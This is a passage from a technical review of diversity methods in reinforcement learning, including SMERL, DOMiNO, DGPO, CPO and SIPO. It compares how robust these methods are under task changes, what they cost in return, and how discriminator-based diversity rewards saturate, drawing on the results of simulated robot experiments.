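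Zahavy and colleagues (2021) showed that a single stochastic policy can do as well as a whole set of policies when an adversary chooses the reward. For example, an agent might have two routes to a goal worth 1. If the adversary has to block one route, a set containing both still earns 1, while a single policy that picks a route at random earns 1/2 on average. But if the adversary can choose instead to halve the payoff on both routes, the set's worst case falls to 1/2, the same as the random policy's. The set therefore has a better worst case only if every change leaves at least one good solution intact, a condition that is part of SMERL's definition of a covered change.

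### The robot experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots. The half-cheetah had to reach a goal three units ahead in an episode of 500 steps. The walker and the hopper had to move forwards for 200 steps, with extra reward for speed up to a limit of 5. After training, the researchers changed each task in three ways and varied the size of each change:

- They put an obstacle in the robot's path, with a height of up to 0.6.
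- They pushed backwards on one joint from step 10 to step 15. The force went up to 1,900 for the half-cheetah and 190 for the other two.
- They switched off four of the half-cheetah's motors, or two on the other robots, from step 10 for up to 100 steps.

The theory fits obstacles better than it fits applied forces or motor failures. A robot that clears an obstacle without touching it can follow the same trajectory as before. An applied force alters the movement of any policy, and a motor failure alters the movement of any policy that was using that motor. The theory holds only approximately for small changes of these two kinds, although Kumar and colleagues treat small changes of all three kinds as covered.

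SMERL trained five policies and had five trial episodes, one for each. The researchers then ran the chosen policy five more times and averaged its returns. They repeated the training with three random seeds and compared SMERL with five other methods:

- SAC with one policy
- SAC with five policies and no diversity reward
- DIAYN, which receives no task reward
- SAC+DIAYN, which adds the diversity reward with a fixed weight
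- RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), which trains one policy against an adversary that pushes the robot's torso and feet

RARL needed five times as many training steps as the others to reach comparable performance on the original task.

SMERL was at least as robust as both versions of SAC in all nine combinations of robot and change. DIAYN solved the tasks only occasionally. RARL did better than single-policy SAC under forces and motor failures, but worse with obstacles, which are unlike the pushes it had trained against. SAC+DIAYN was usually worse than SMERL or about equal to it, but did better when the walker's motors failed and somewhat better when the walker met an obstacle.

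SAC with five policies also beat SAC with one in every combination except the half-cheetah with an obstacle, so some of SMERL's advantage over a single policy may come from having five attempts. Comparing SMERL with five-policy SAC is more useful, because both methods use the same number of trials and only SMERL rewards diversity.

### Which policy takes over?

The returns of the individual policies show whether SMERL used its fallbacks. These are the half-cheetah's results under increasing force, from one training run. Returns closer to zero are better.

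| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 | 5 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 | 1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 | 3 |
| 700 | −1,046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1,758.8 | −913.9 | 3 |
| 900 | −1,249.3 | −1,238.3 | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 | 2 |

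Policy 5 was the best of the five on the original task. It would score about 201 lower than the best policy at a force of 300, and 386 lower at 500. At 900, the choice of policy hardly matters. Even the best one does little better than standing still, since a half-cheetah that never left its starting point would score −1,500 (500 steps at a distance of 3).

The ranking of the policies is also erratic. Policy 3 did better when pushed with a force of 500 than with a force of 300. Some policies may have done well because they happened to be in a favourable posture when the push came, rather than because they had learned a sturdier way of running.

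The hopper gives a clearer example of a fallback. The policy that did best on the original task still returned 667.5 under a push of force 50, but only 376.3 at 70 and 191.0 at 90. Another policy returned 630.0 at 70 and 635.2 at 90, so switching to it more than tripled the return under the strongest push shown.

Switching policies helped less in other tests. One walker policy was the best at every force up to 50. At 70, switching raised the return only from 474.8 to 513.9, and at 90 no policy returned more than 122.2. When the half-cheetah faced obstacles, policy 5 had the highest return at every obstacle height. The obstacles barely affected its return, which stayed between −74.3 and −68.0, so there was no need to switch.

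### How much the experiments establish

Three seeds are very few, and the graphs make the results look more precise than they are. The shaded band around each average extends half a standard deviation either way. With three runs, a conventional 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.5 standard deviations, five times as far. The consistency of SMERL's advantage over the other methods across robots and task changes is more convincing than any single comparison.

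Kumar and colleagues also used a changed task to choose the diversity weight and tolerance, picking the values that worked best when the half-cheetah faced an obstacle 0.2 high. This conflicts with the method's purpose of preparing for unspecified changes. They tuned SAC+DIAYN and RARL on the same obstacle, so those methods benefited too. They also kept the same settings for the walker and the hopper, which makes those results a fairer test. But SMERL's robustness depended on the tolerance, and someone without a changed task to test on would not know which value to use.

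The researchers concede that SMERL fails when the task changes greatly. In the walker's force tests, they measured how far the best policy for each changed task would fall short of the best return on the original task. As this shortfall grew, SMERL's return on the changed task fell. They expect the method to suit local changes, such as a few new obstacles in a robot's surroundings, where another near-optimal path probably exists.

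### Does the diversity matter, or only the number?

A later experiment separates the effect of diversity from the effect of having more policies. Zahavy and colleagues tested DOMiNO on a simulated walker that had learned to stand or walk. They changed its body or its physics in four ways and added a motor failure modelled on SMERL's. For each method, they trained ten policies with 20 random seeds, ran every policy for ten episodes on the changed task, and then ran the best one for 40 more episodes.

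Ten policies trained only on the task reward did about as well as one, which suggests that training found the same solution each time. DOMiNO matched the single policy when the changes were small and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large. This is stronger evidence that differences between policies help than SMERL's own experiments provide. However, all the diverse methods in the test used DOMiNO's reward for distance between average features, so the result is not direct evidence for using a discriminator.

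The researchers chose the settings for this test using only results on the original task. For their version of SMERL, they chose a diversity weight of 0.5, which did worse on the changed tasks than a weight of 1. The weight that looks best on the original task may therefore not be the best for changed tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about SMERL's original tuning.

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a two-legged robot on flat ground and tested it on rougher terrain. Diversity helped with stumps and pits but made little difference on stairs. Performance still dropped sharply on all three.

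### Small changes and large ones

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) tested SMERL with its original discriminator. The researchers trained an ant, a half-cheetah and a walker to run forwards, then varied either gravity or the strength of one leg, using 20 values for each. They gave SMERL and DIAYN with task reward five skills each and used five seeds.

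SMERL did better than DIAYN with task reward when the changes were small. On the ant, it led by more than 20% of the maximum return while the leg's strength stayed within 25% of normal. When the strength changed by more than 60%, DIAYN with task reward did better with weakened legs, and the two methods performed about the same with strengthened ones. The gravity tests showed a similar pattern.

SMERL's tolerance may explain this. A policy that hops on one leg may be too slow to count as near-optimal on an undamaged robot, so SMERL would give it no diversity reward. If a leg fails completely, that policy could be the best one. A fixed weighted sum sets no minimum return, so it can keep the policy in the set. This may also be why SAC+DIAYN did better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed, although neither experiment tested the explanation directly.

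Chalumeau and colleagues also tested *quality-diversity* algorithms, which keep a large collection of policies and sort them by behaviour. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the highest-scoring policy in each. PGA-MAP-Elites, a version that also uses gradients, matched the discriminator methods when changes were below 50%. Quality-diversity algorithms did best in 10 of the 12 most extreme tests. With gravity at a quarter of its normal strength, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its return, while the methods based on mutual information lost at least 60%.

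Every method trained for two hours on the same graphics processor, but in that time SMERL took about 10 million steps and PGA-MAP-Elites about 180 million. The collections could also hold 1,024 policies, compared with SMERL's five, and the researchers ran each policy 100 times on the changed task before choosing one. Testing a full collection this way would take more than 100,000 episodes, compared with 500 for five skills. Such testing is feasible in a simulator, but not on a damaged robot that can try each policy only once.

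A description of behaviour chosen by the designer can also help. PGA-MAP-Elites sorted the running policies by how long each foot touched the ground, which is useful preparation for a damaged leg. PGA-AURORA, a variant that learned its own description, lost about as much return as the methods based on mutual information.

*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (QDAC) has a similar advantage in its own adaptation tests, which also include SMERL with a discriminator. The tests used ten seeds and put hurdles in front of a humanoid, disabled its left knee, changed gravity for an ant, and changed the ground friction for a walker. A version of QDAC that learns a model of its environment cleared higher hurdles than any other method, but it had been trained to vary the height of the lowest foot, so it had already learned to jump before the hurdles were added. The version without a model also beat SMERL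 on friction, and kept the humanoid walking with no control of its left knee. SMERL's set is more general because nobody has to choose which behaviour should vary, but it is less likely to contain the particular movement that a changed task requires.

### Finding the right policy

A good fallback is useful only if the trials identify it. Suppose two policies have average returns of 850 and 800, each with a standard deviation of 50 across episodes. If returns are normally distributed, choosing the policy with the higher return after one trial of each selects the worse policy about 24% of the time. Comparing averages over ten trials of each reduces the error rate to about 1%. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by having each policy take its average action during testing instead of sampling one, which makes a single trial more reliable.

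In Zahavy and colleagues' experiments, more trials led to better choices of policy, but most of the benefit came early. About 30 episodes shared among ten policies were enough to beat the single policy. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (2025) gives a theoretical guarantee for the same procedure. If a set is very likely to contain a policy within ε of the best on a new task, then enough trials of each policy will, with high probability, select one that is only slightly worse than that policy. The total number of trials needed is proportional to the size of the set. The guarantee assumes that the set covers the distribution that new tasks come from. SMERL trains on one task, so nothing ensures that its set covers new tasks.

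An agent can also keep training after the task changes instead of choosing among finished policies. Kumar and colleagues suggest using gradient-based optimisation instead of plain trial and error. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) compares exploration methods for agents that keep learning after a change. Randomness and explicit diversity in exploration made adaptation more efficient, but the methods that learned the original task best did not always adapt best.

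## What does the diversity term cost in task performance?

Training a diverse set of policies instead of a single one can have four costs, and papers often report only one of them:

- The average policy may return less. This matters to someone who picks policies at random, for example to vary an opponent in a game.
- The worst policy may return less. This matters if any policy might have to replace another.
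- The best policy may return less. This matters if the other policies exist only to help find it.
- Training may need more data, computing time and tuning.

A diversity reward can lower the average performance of a set of policies while improving the best one. Suppose four policies control a robot that looks for charging points. Ordinary training leads all four to the nearest point, which gives a task reward of 80. With a diversity reward, one policy stays at that point, another finds a hidden point that gives 100, and the other two end up at points that give 50 and 30. The average task reward falls from 80 to 65, while the highest rises from 80 to 100.

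| | Ordinary training | With the diversity reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average policy | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| Worst policy | 80 | 30 | −50 |
| Best policy | 80 | 100 | +20 |

Diversity raises the best return here but lowers the average, so whether it appears to help depends on which one is reported. The best return can rise only because ordinary training missed the best solution. If all four policies had already earned 100, diversity could not have improved any of them.

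With a fixed weighted sum, the limit on the loss applies only to the average across policies. No policy can beat the best achievable return, so one of N policies can lose at most N times the average loss. In the earlier example of five policies with an average loss of at most 161, one policy could lose 805 if the others lost nothing.

A researcher can also accept extra training instead of lower return. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that DIAYN's reward can conflict with the task reward and that simply adding the two may prevent convergence. They therefore trained the skills first, without task reward, and used the remaining training steps for the task. This removes the conflict from the final objective but leaves fewer steps for learning the task.

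### SMERL on the unchanged task

Kumar and colleagues give the return of each SMERL policy on the task it trained on, from one training run per robot:

| Robot | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 894.2 | 854.6 | 793.8 | 853.5 | 856.3 | 850.5 |
| Hopper | 663.9 | 658.0 | 612.6 | 630.0 | 630.8 | 639.1 |
| Half-cheetah | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 | −91.2 |

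The walker's worst policy is 11% below its best, and its average policy is 5% below. For the hopper, the gaps are 8% and 4%. The worst-policy gaps are close to SMERL's 10% tolerance, but SMERL measures that tolerance from the return of a preliminary SAC run, not from the best policy in the set. The walker's policy 3 therefore meets the constraint only if the SAC run returned 882 or less.

The table doesn't include SAC, so it can't show whether the diversity term reduced the best policy's performance. In the robustness tests, SMERL's chosen policy outperformed SAC even when the change to the task was small. This suggests that the best of the five policies lost little or no performance, although choosing the best of five gives SMERL an advantage over a single policy.

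The half-cheetah's returns are negative, so "10% of the SAC return" is ambiguous and makes sense only as 10% of the absolute value. If the SAC run also returned −72.3, the threshold is −79.5, and only policies 4 and 5 pass. Policy 3 would pass only if the SAC run had returned about −121 or worse.

A percentage difference in return also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The half-cheetah's worst return is 84% further below zero than its best. Adding 3 to the reward at each of the 500 steps would raise every return by 1,500 without changing which policy is best. The best and worst policies would then return 1,427.7 and 1,366.9, a gap of 4%. The 4% figure describes the loss more meaningfully because a robot that never moves earns zero on the shifted scale.

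The returns are also noisy. The half-cheetah's policy 3 returned −79.1 with a low obstacle in its path and −87.5 under a light push, both much better than its −133.1 on the unchanged task. The walker's policy 3 also did better under a light push (825.3) than on the unchanged task (793.8). Some of the gap between the best and worst policies may therefore come from unlucky episodes, and one training run per robot is too few to tell how large the real gap is.

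### The cost of a reference return

SMERL needs a reference return from the SAC run before it can start. On one graphics processor, each method took 6 hours on the walker and hopper and 1.5 hours on the half-cheetah, so the preliminary run roughly doubles the training time for a new task. SMERL itself used as many simulation steps in total for its five policies as SAC used for one.

Tuning adds to the training time. Kumar and colleagues tried four diversity weights and three tolerances on the half-cheetah. Training every combination would have taken 12 runs, or about 18 hours, for a task that SAC learns in 1.5 hours. Chalumeau and colleagues found that quality-diversity algorithms were less sensitive to their settings than methods based on mutual information, so they should need less time for tuning.

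DOMiNO doesn't need a preliminary run because it gets the reference return from its task-only policy during training. The drawback is that this policy isn't trained for diversity.

### DGPO: first different, then good

SMERL gives the diversity reward only to policies that already do the task well. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, found that policies trained this way were only variations on one solution. Their method, Diversity-Guided Policy Optimization, makes the policies differ before they learn the task.

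DGPO trains a discriminator on states, as DIAYN does, but its reward compares each policy with its closest rival:

r_diversity = min over z′ ≠ z of log [ q(z|s) / (q(z|s) + q(z′|s)) ].

If the discriminator gives the policy and its closest rival equal probability, the reward is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The reward rises towards zero as the discriminator gives the rival less probability. Mutual information compares each policy with the average of the set, so one very distinctive policy can raise it even when two others are similar.

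The method has two thresholds: δ for diversity and R_target for return. Together they determine what the policy receives at each step:

| Diversity | Return | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below δ | Below R_target | Diversity reward |
| At least δ | Below R_target | Task reward |
| At least δ | At least R_target | Task reward + diversity reward |
| Below δ | At least R_target | 2 × diversity reward |

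At the start of training, the policies learn only to differ from one another. Once they are distinct enough, they learn the task, and each explores its own region. When the return reaches the target, the diversity reward applies again. Chen and colleagues concede that combining the two constraints in one reward is an approximation, but in their experiments the two stages did not overlap.

DGPO also needs a preliminary run with MAPPO, a standard algorithm. Chen and colleagues multiply that run's expected return by 0.9 if positive and by 1.1 if negative, which avoids the ambiguity in SMERL's tolerance. They then choose δ by trying three values.

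One test of DGPO used a small navigation task in which a single agent starts in the centre and has to reach any of four landmarks, so there are four optimal solutions. Over five seeds, DGPO found all four, while DIAYN with task reward found two and SMERL and MAPPO found one each. RSPO, which learns strategies one after another, also found all four, but it earned less reward than DGPO, which converged more than 1.7 times as fast. On a harder version with three cooperating agents and two optimal solutions, DGPO was more than 15 times as fast as RSPO.

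When DGPO trained ten policies at once, they averaged 86.27 points out of a possible 100 in the Atari game Boxing, where they learned to attack from different directions. On a walking task for a simulated two-legged robot, ten policies averaged 759.3 out of 1,000. These scores show that ten different policies can be competent on average, though individual policies could still be weak. No single-policy score is given for comparison, so the results don't show how much training for diversity lowered performance.

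A separate test of DGPO shows the loss in performance more directly. Once the return reaches R_target, it stays there while diversity keeps rising. DGPO therefore loses as much return as its threshold allows, as DOMiNO does.

### When only one policy has to be good

Diversity can also help train one strong policy. *SAPG* (Singla, Agarwal and Pathak, 2024) applies it to training in simulators that run tens of thousands of copies of a task in parallel. Under PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, a single policy tries nearly the same actions in all the copies, so extra copies eventually stop helping. SAPG divides the copies among one *leader*, whose return is the only one that matters in the end, and several *followers*. Each follower learns from its own experience, and the leader learns from its own and the followers'.

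SAPG has no discriminator. Its followers differ because each has a few parameters of its own and they receive entropy bonuses of different sizes, so some act more randomly than others.

*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) examines how much follower policies should differ, using one leader and five followers in 24,576 parallel environments.

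The leader has to correct a follower's data for the difference between the two policies. It weights each action by

w = π_L(a|s) / π_F(a|s),

the probability that the leader would take the action divided by the probability that the follower would. If a follower takes an action half the time and the leader would take it 5% of the time, the weight is 0.1. When a few samples have very large weights, the others contribute almost nothing. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this loss. Ten samples, nine with weight 0.1 and one with weight 9.1, are worth about 1.2 equally weighted samples, an effective rate of 0.12.

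Shitanda and colleagues prove that

E|1 − w| ≤ √(2·KL(π_F ‖ π_L)).

The left-hand side is the average amount by which the weights deviate from 1 over the follower's actions. It equals the total absolute difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds this difference in terms of KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 nats keeps the average deviation at or below 0.2. Large deviations also bias the update, because PPO ignores some samples whose weights are too far from 1.

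However, the bound doesn't guarantee that the data will be useful. Suppose a leader takes a rare action 1% of the time and a follower takes it 0.01% of the time. The divergence is below 0.01 nats and the average deviation is only 0.02, but the rare action has a weight of 100, which lowers the effective rate to about 0.5. Whether limiting divergence saves data in practice therefore has to be measured.

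Their method, Coupled Policy Optimization (CPO), keeps the followers close to the leader by also training them on the leader's data, with more weight on actions that turned out well. A setting λ controls how strongly this holds them back, and smaller values hold them closer. The researchers measured the effective rate after five billion steps, on a simulated ShadowHand that turns a cube and on a robot arm and hand that reorient an object:

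| Method | ShadowHand | Arm and hand |
|---|---|---|
| SAPG | 0.022 | 0.110 |
| CPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.763 | 0.721 |
| CPO, λ = 0.2 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| CPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| CPO, λ = 0.05 | 0.941 | 0.938 |

On ShadowHand, the effective sample size was about 2% of the number of samples collected under SAPG, compared with 76% to 94% under CPO. These CPO runs did not use a discriminator reward, so the improvement comes from coupling the followers to the leader.

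The final scores improved much less. The next table shows averages over five seeds after 20 billion steps. Population-based training (PBT) trains policies with different settings and replaces the weakest, but doesn't share data between policies. The last four tasks use a robot arm and hand, or two of each, and their scores are the number of successes per episode.

| Task | PPO | PBT | SAPG | CPO |
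|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowHand | 10,661 | 10,294 | 12,882 | 13,762 |
| AllegroHand | 10,439 | 13,239 | 11,989 | 14,421 |
| Regrasping | 0.76 | 35.26 | 37.20 | 37.44 |
| Reorientation | 1.04 | 2.92 | 38.79 | 43.75 |
| Throwing | 15.69 | 19.08 | 22.51 | 21.69 |
| Reorientation with two arms | 1.41 | 26.43 | 5.11 | 35.30 |

On ShadowHand, the effective rate rose about fortyfold while the score rose by 7%. Most of SAPG's data there were nearly useless to the leader, but with so many parallel environments, the rest was enough to learn from. Losing data apparently did much more harm on the two-arm task, where even PBT did better than SAPG.

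Using several policies raised the best return on these tasks, often by a large amount. Single-policy PPO averaged about one success per episode at regrasping and at reorientation, while SAPG and CPO averaged 37 or more. Too much difference between the policies took away some of that gain. The regrasping result fits this explanation, because SAPG's followers didn't noticeably drift from the leader on that task, and CPO had almost nothing to improve.

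However, some of CPO's advantage may come from the data its followers learn from rather than from keeping the policies close together. CPO's followers learn from the leader's data as well as their own, while SAPG's followers learn only from their own.

CPO's extra calculations increase training time by about 24%. On many tasks, it still reaches SAPG's final score sooner because it needs about half as many steps.

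### What the discriminator added

CPO also has an optional discriminator reward, inspired by DIAYN, to keep the followers from becoming too similar. The discriminator predicts which policy produced a given state and action. Each follower, but not the leader, receives λ_adv·log q, where q is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct policy. Adding this reward brings CPO's total increase in training time over SAPG to 52%.

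To isolate the effect of the discriminator reward, Shitanda and colleagues trained three versions of CPO on ShadowHand and AllegroHand: the complete method, one without the discriminator reward, and one without the coupling to the leader. Removing the discriminator reward changed the results only marginally, and they tended to vary less between seeds. Removing the coupling made the results worse, and the followers drifted far from the leader.

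With and without the reward, the discriminator's loss settled at about log 6 (1.79), the same as random guessing among six policies. The researchers could make the policies easy to identify by increasing λ_adv, but when they tuned it for performance, they chose 0.01 on ShadowHand and 0.001 on AllegroHand. They set it to zero on the other eight of their ten tasks.

When the discriminator is at chance level, the diversity reward on ShadowHand is 0.01·log(1/6), or about −0.018 per step, whatever the follower does. CPO leaves out the −log p(z) term that would cancel this small constant penalty. Shitanda and colleagues suggest that the penalty might make unexplored states look more attractive, an effect that would be unrelated to telling policies apart.

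The discriminator had almost no influence in the tuned version, so Shitanda and colleagues' results are poor evidence that a discriminator harms task performance. They do suggest that a stronger discriminator reward didn't help the leader, since tuning would otherwise have selected one. SAPG's low effective rates are a separate issue. In another test, Shitanda and colleagues found that SAPG's entropy bonus consistently increased the divergence between its policies.

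### How many good solutions there are

The loss in return depends mostly on the task. Suppose its distinct solutions have returns R₁ ≥ R₂ ≥ R₃ and so on, and that each policy has to use a different one. The smallest possible average loss for N policies is

R₁ − (R₁ + … + R_N)/N,

and the worst policy loses at least R₁ − R_N. In the navigation task with four equally good landmarks, four policies lose nothing. If the solutions return 100, 95, 90 and 20, three policies lose 5 on average, but four lose 23.75 and the worst loses 80. A set can therefore be cheap until it outgrows the supply of good solutions.

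Chen and colleagues tested this situation by training three policies on the harder navigation task, which has only two optimal solutions. When they replaced DGPO's diversity measure with mutual information, two policies behaved alike and the third differently. Perfectly distinguishing the similar pair from the third policy gives mutual information of 0.64 nats, more than half the maximum of log 3, and this was enough for training to stop increasing diversity. With DGPO's measure, training kept making the similar pair more different. DGPO allows this because a policy can move away from an optimal solution as long as its return stays above a target.

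Crowding can even make it worthwhile for policies to do the task badly. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a diversity objective without a discriminator. It adds up the policies' returns and subtracts a penalty for each pair that behaves alike, and the penalty is larger when both policies have high returns. If N policies are identical, the objective gives each one's task return a weight of

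1 − (N − 1)/2.

The task weight is 0.5 for two policies, 0 for three and −0.5 for four. Four policies that share the only good solution would each improve the objective by performing worse. The researchers found that negative weights made training extremely unstable and led to degenerate behaviour from which policies could not easily recover, so they fixed the weight at 1. With this change, their method, RePPO, matched the task performance of ordinary PPO on Atari games played from screen images, with much greater diversity.

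If a task has only one good solution, policies that take clearly different approaches must lose return, whatever the weight on the diversity term. Policies that keep their return can still earn some diversity reward if the discriminator can identify them from small differences in how they carry out that solution.

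## Why can policies be easy to tell apart and still nearly alike?

Suppose two robots start at the same spot. Under one pair of policies, they move to positions 1 cm apart and stand still. Under another pair, they run in opposite directions for the whole episode. In both cases, a discriminator that receives accurate positions can identify the robot almost every time. Each robot therefore receives a reward of about log 2, or 0.69, at nearly every step, and the runners get no extra reward for being farther apart.

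Suppose each robot's position varies around its average by 1 mm (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). The mutual information between position and policy then grows with distance as follows:

| Distance between the robots | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.11 |
| 2 mm | 0.34 |
| 4 mm | 0.63 |
| 1 cm | 0.69 |
| 100 m | 0.69 |

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) calls mutual information "metric-agnostic". Its value depends only on probabilities, not on the distances between states. Stretching the whole scene tenfold, including the 1 mm variation, would leave every value in the table unchanged.

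Training more policies raises the objective's maximum, log N, but doesn't force the policies to spread out. A hundred robots spaced 1 cm apart fit within a metre and earn almost the full log 100 (about 4.61). A robot with 12 joints, each with two clearly different settings, has 4,096 poses, so a hundred policies can each hold a different pose without taking a step. Since many sets of policies reach the maximum, training may settle on whichever is easiest to learn, and holding a pose is usually easier to learn than running.

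### How far random actions help

Eysenbach and colleagues relied on action entropy to push skills apart. Randomness does help, because the distances in the table scale with the variation in position. If each robot wanders by 10 cm instead of 1 mm, the robots have to be about 40 cm apart to reach 0.63 nats and about a metre apart to reach 0.69.

Randomness therefore sets a minimum spacing of several times the distance the robots wander. Beyond that spacing, the reward is as flat as before. The entropy bonus also rewards random actions even when they don't move the robot, so a robot on its back can get the bonus by waving its legs at random. The remedy should work best for an agent like a point moving in a box, where each action directly changes the position.

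### Getting stuck at a local optimum

The convexity that Zahavy and colleagues proved causes a separate problem, because training can stop at a local optimum. With exact probabilities, the part of the objective that belongs to policy z is

Σ d_z(s)·log p(z|s) = KL(d_z ‖ d̄) + log p(z),

where the sum runs over states, and d_z and d̄ are again the state distributions of the policy and of the whole set. The KL divergence is zero when the policy behaves like the average and rises as the policy moves away in any direction, so training climbs whichever slope the policy starts on.

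For example, suppose there are only two states, A and B, and a fixed policy spends 40% of its time in A. A second policy would reach a divergence of 0.36 by always staying in A, or 0.22 by always staying in B. If the second policy starts by spending 30% of its time in A, it makes 43% of the two policies' combined visits to A and 54% of their visits to B. The reward is therefore higher in B, so the second policy shifts towards B until it always stays there, with a divergence of 0.22.

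In DIAYN, the first policy would also be learning, so it would move to A and the pair would reach log 2. The local optimum is a more serious problem when earlier policies stay fixed, as in Zahavy and colleagues' procedure, which trains policies one after another. They concede that the local optima may all be nearly as good as the best one, as they often are for deep networks, and recommend treating the result as an observation about DIAYN's optimisation problem. Avoiding local optima would still not force the policies further apart, because the robots standing 1 cm apart have already reached the objective's maximum.

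Zahavy and colleagues also compared discrimination with two explicit measures of difference. Both describe a policy by the average positions and velocities of its joints. One rewards a new policy for differing from the average of the earlier policies, and the other for differing from the most similar one. They trained sets of eight policies for a simulated two-legged walker, with a target of at least 90% of the best return. With the second measure, the walker learned to stand on either leg, spread its legs and stamp. Discrimination produced some variety, but less than the second measure did.

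Some researchers believe that policies trained on the task are already distinguishable, and that the algorithm then fails to escape these local optima. Saturation of the diversity reward could explain much of this on its own. If two ordinary standing policies differ slightly in posture, an accurate discriminator already gives them most of the possible diversity reward, so becoming more different would add little.

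The evidence is weak. The researchers judged variety by eye, from videos and still images, because they saw no agreed way to measure it. They also didn't repeat the experiments with different random seeds. They used a formula that compares the current state with each policy's average features instead of a trained discriminator. The formula gives similar postures similar probabilities, whereas a trained network can learn a sharp boundary between them, so the test is only indirect evidence about DIAYN.

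A discriminator can also produce differences that a distance measure detects. *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* trained policies for a four-legged robot from recorded data, using a discriminator and a limit on how far each policy could depart from an expert. When the researchers loosened the limit, the distance between the policies' average features grew. The policies held their bodies at different heights while moving forwards about as fast as the expert. Without the discriminator, the policies were nearly identical. However, the discriminator tended to collapse to equal probabilities for all policies, so the researchers added a second bonus, and the result can't be attributed to mutual information alone.

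### Measuring distance between states

The grid that Fu and colleagues used also shows how measures based on state distributions fail. One route follows the upper edge, another stays near that edge, and a third keeps well away from it. The first route shares only the start and goal cells with each of the others, so both are equally different from it under a measure of overlap, although a person would say that the third route differs more. Mutual information has the same fault because it also depends only on overlap.

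One proposal is to measure the distance between the states that two policies visit, for example with the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one policy's visits into the other's. This distance is 5.7 between two routes near the diagonal and 11.3 between a diagonal route and an edge route, which matches the intuition that the second pair differs more.

SIPO (State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization) trains policies one at a time. Each policy maximises return while staying at least a distance δ from every earlier one. SIPO sets no minimum return, so a mediocre policy can qualify if it is different enough.

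Training one policy at a time is easier, but an early choice could block better ones later. Fu and colleagues prove that halving the required distance prevents this from lowering the total return. If SIPO's set had a lower total return than the best set whose members are all at least δ apart, one of SIPO's policies, say the fourth, would have to return less than each of the four best policies in the other set. SIPO could have missed all four only if each was less than δ/2 from one of its first three policies. At least two of the four would then be that close to the same policy, and so less than δ from each other, which contradicts the set's definition.

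SIPO comes in two versions. The kernel version penalises a policy for visiting states close to those of earlier policies. The penalty is almost zero beyond a certain distance, so this version saturates too, but the designer chooses that distance. The Wasserstein version trains a network to give high scores to the new policy's states and low scores to an earlier policy's. A limit on the network's slope caps the difference between two scores in proportion to the distance between the states, so the diversity reward can keep increasing as the new policy moves further away.

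Fu and colleagues tested sets of four policies on a simulated humanoid, using five seeds, and in three football scenarios, using three seeds. They measured variety for the humanoid by differences in joint torques, and for football by the number of distinct passing routes.

| Method | Humanoid return | Torque difference | Routes, three against one | Routes, counter-attack | Routes, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
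| Ordinary training, different seeds | 5,299 | Not given | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| SMERL | 4,253 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| SIPO, kernel | 3,508 | 0.53 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| SIPO, Wasserstein | 3,763 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

SMERL found fewer football strategies than four training runs that differed only in their seeds. On the humanoid task, SMERL lost a fifth of the return and gained almost no variety. SIPO's Wasserstein version lost 29% of the return on the same task, but its policies did differ.

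It is hard to attribute all of this to the discriminator. Fu and colleagues reimplemented SMERL with a different learning algorithm and gave the diversity reward a weight of 0.1, whereas the original robot experiments used 10. Their version of DOMiNO, which rewards distance and has no discriminator, also scored about 0.01 on the humanoid. Both methods limit how much return a policy may lose and, in their original form, train one shared network. Either feature could have kept the policies similar.

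The football tests also show how hard it is to measure variety. Fu and colleagues first measured it by estimating how widely the players' states spread. A set of policies that kept passing to the same player scored 0.0397, slightly more than the 0.0378 for a set with four different passing strategies. The researchers switched to counting passing routes, which requires someone to decide that passing matters most.

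SIPO also requires a choice of features, because it measures the distance between policies only over the features it is given. In football, Fu and colleagues used the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. When they added the players' actions to the kernel version's input, the number of strategies it found in the corner scenario fell from 2.7 to 1.0. The Wasserstein version was more robust, and still found three strategies in the three-against-one scenario when its input included random noise. Fu and colleagues nevertheless warn that with many irrelevant features, policies may differ only in those features, and they recommend selecting relevant ones.

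### Choosing what the discriminator sees

The simplest remedy is to restrict the discriminator's input, as Eysenbach and colleagues did when they gave it only the ant's centre of mass. If the discriminator receives only f(s), a function of the state, the objective becomes I(f(S);Z), which cannot exceed I(S;Z) because f(s) contains no information that s lacks. With this restriction, the discriminator cannot distinguish two ants that hold different poses in the same place, so the difference in pose earns no diversity reward.

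Restricting the discriminator to chosen features changes which differences count, but not how large they have to be. Two policies whose centres of mass are 1 cm apart can still receive a diversity reward of log 2. The restriction works when small differences in the chosen feature are hard to maintain, or when the policies' randomness hides them. It also rules out skills that nobody thought to ask for, and finding such skills was part of the appeal of training without a task.

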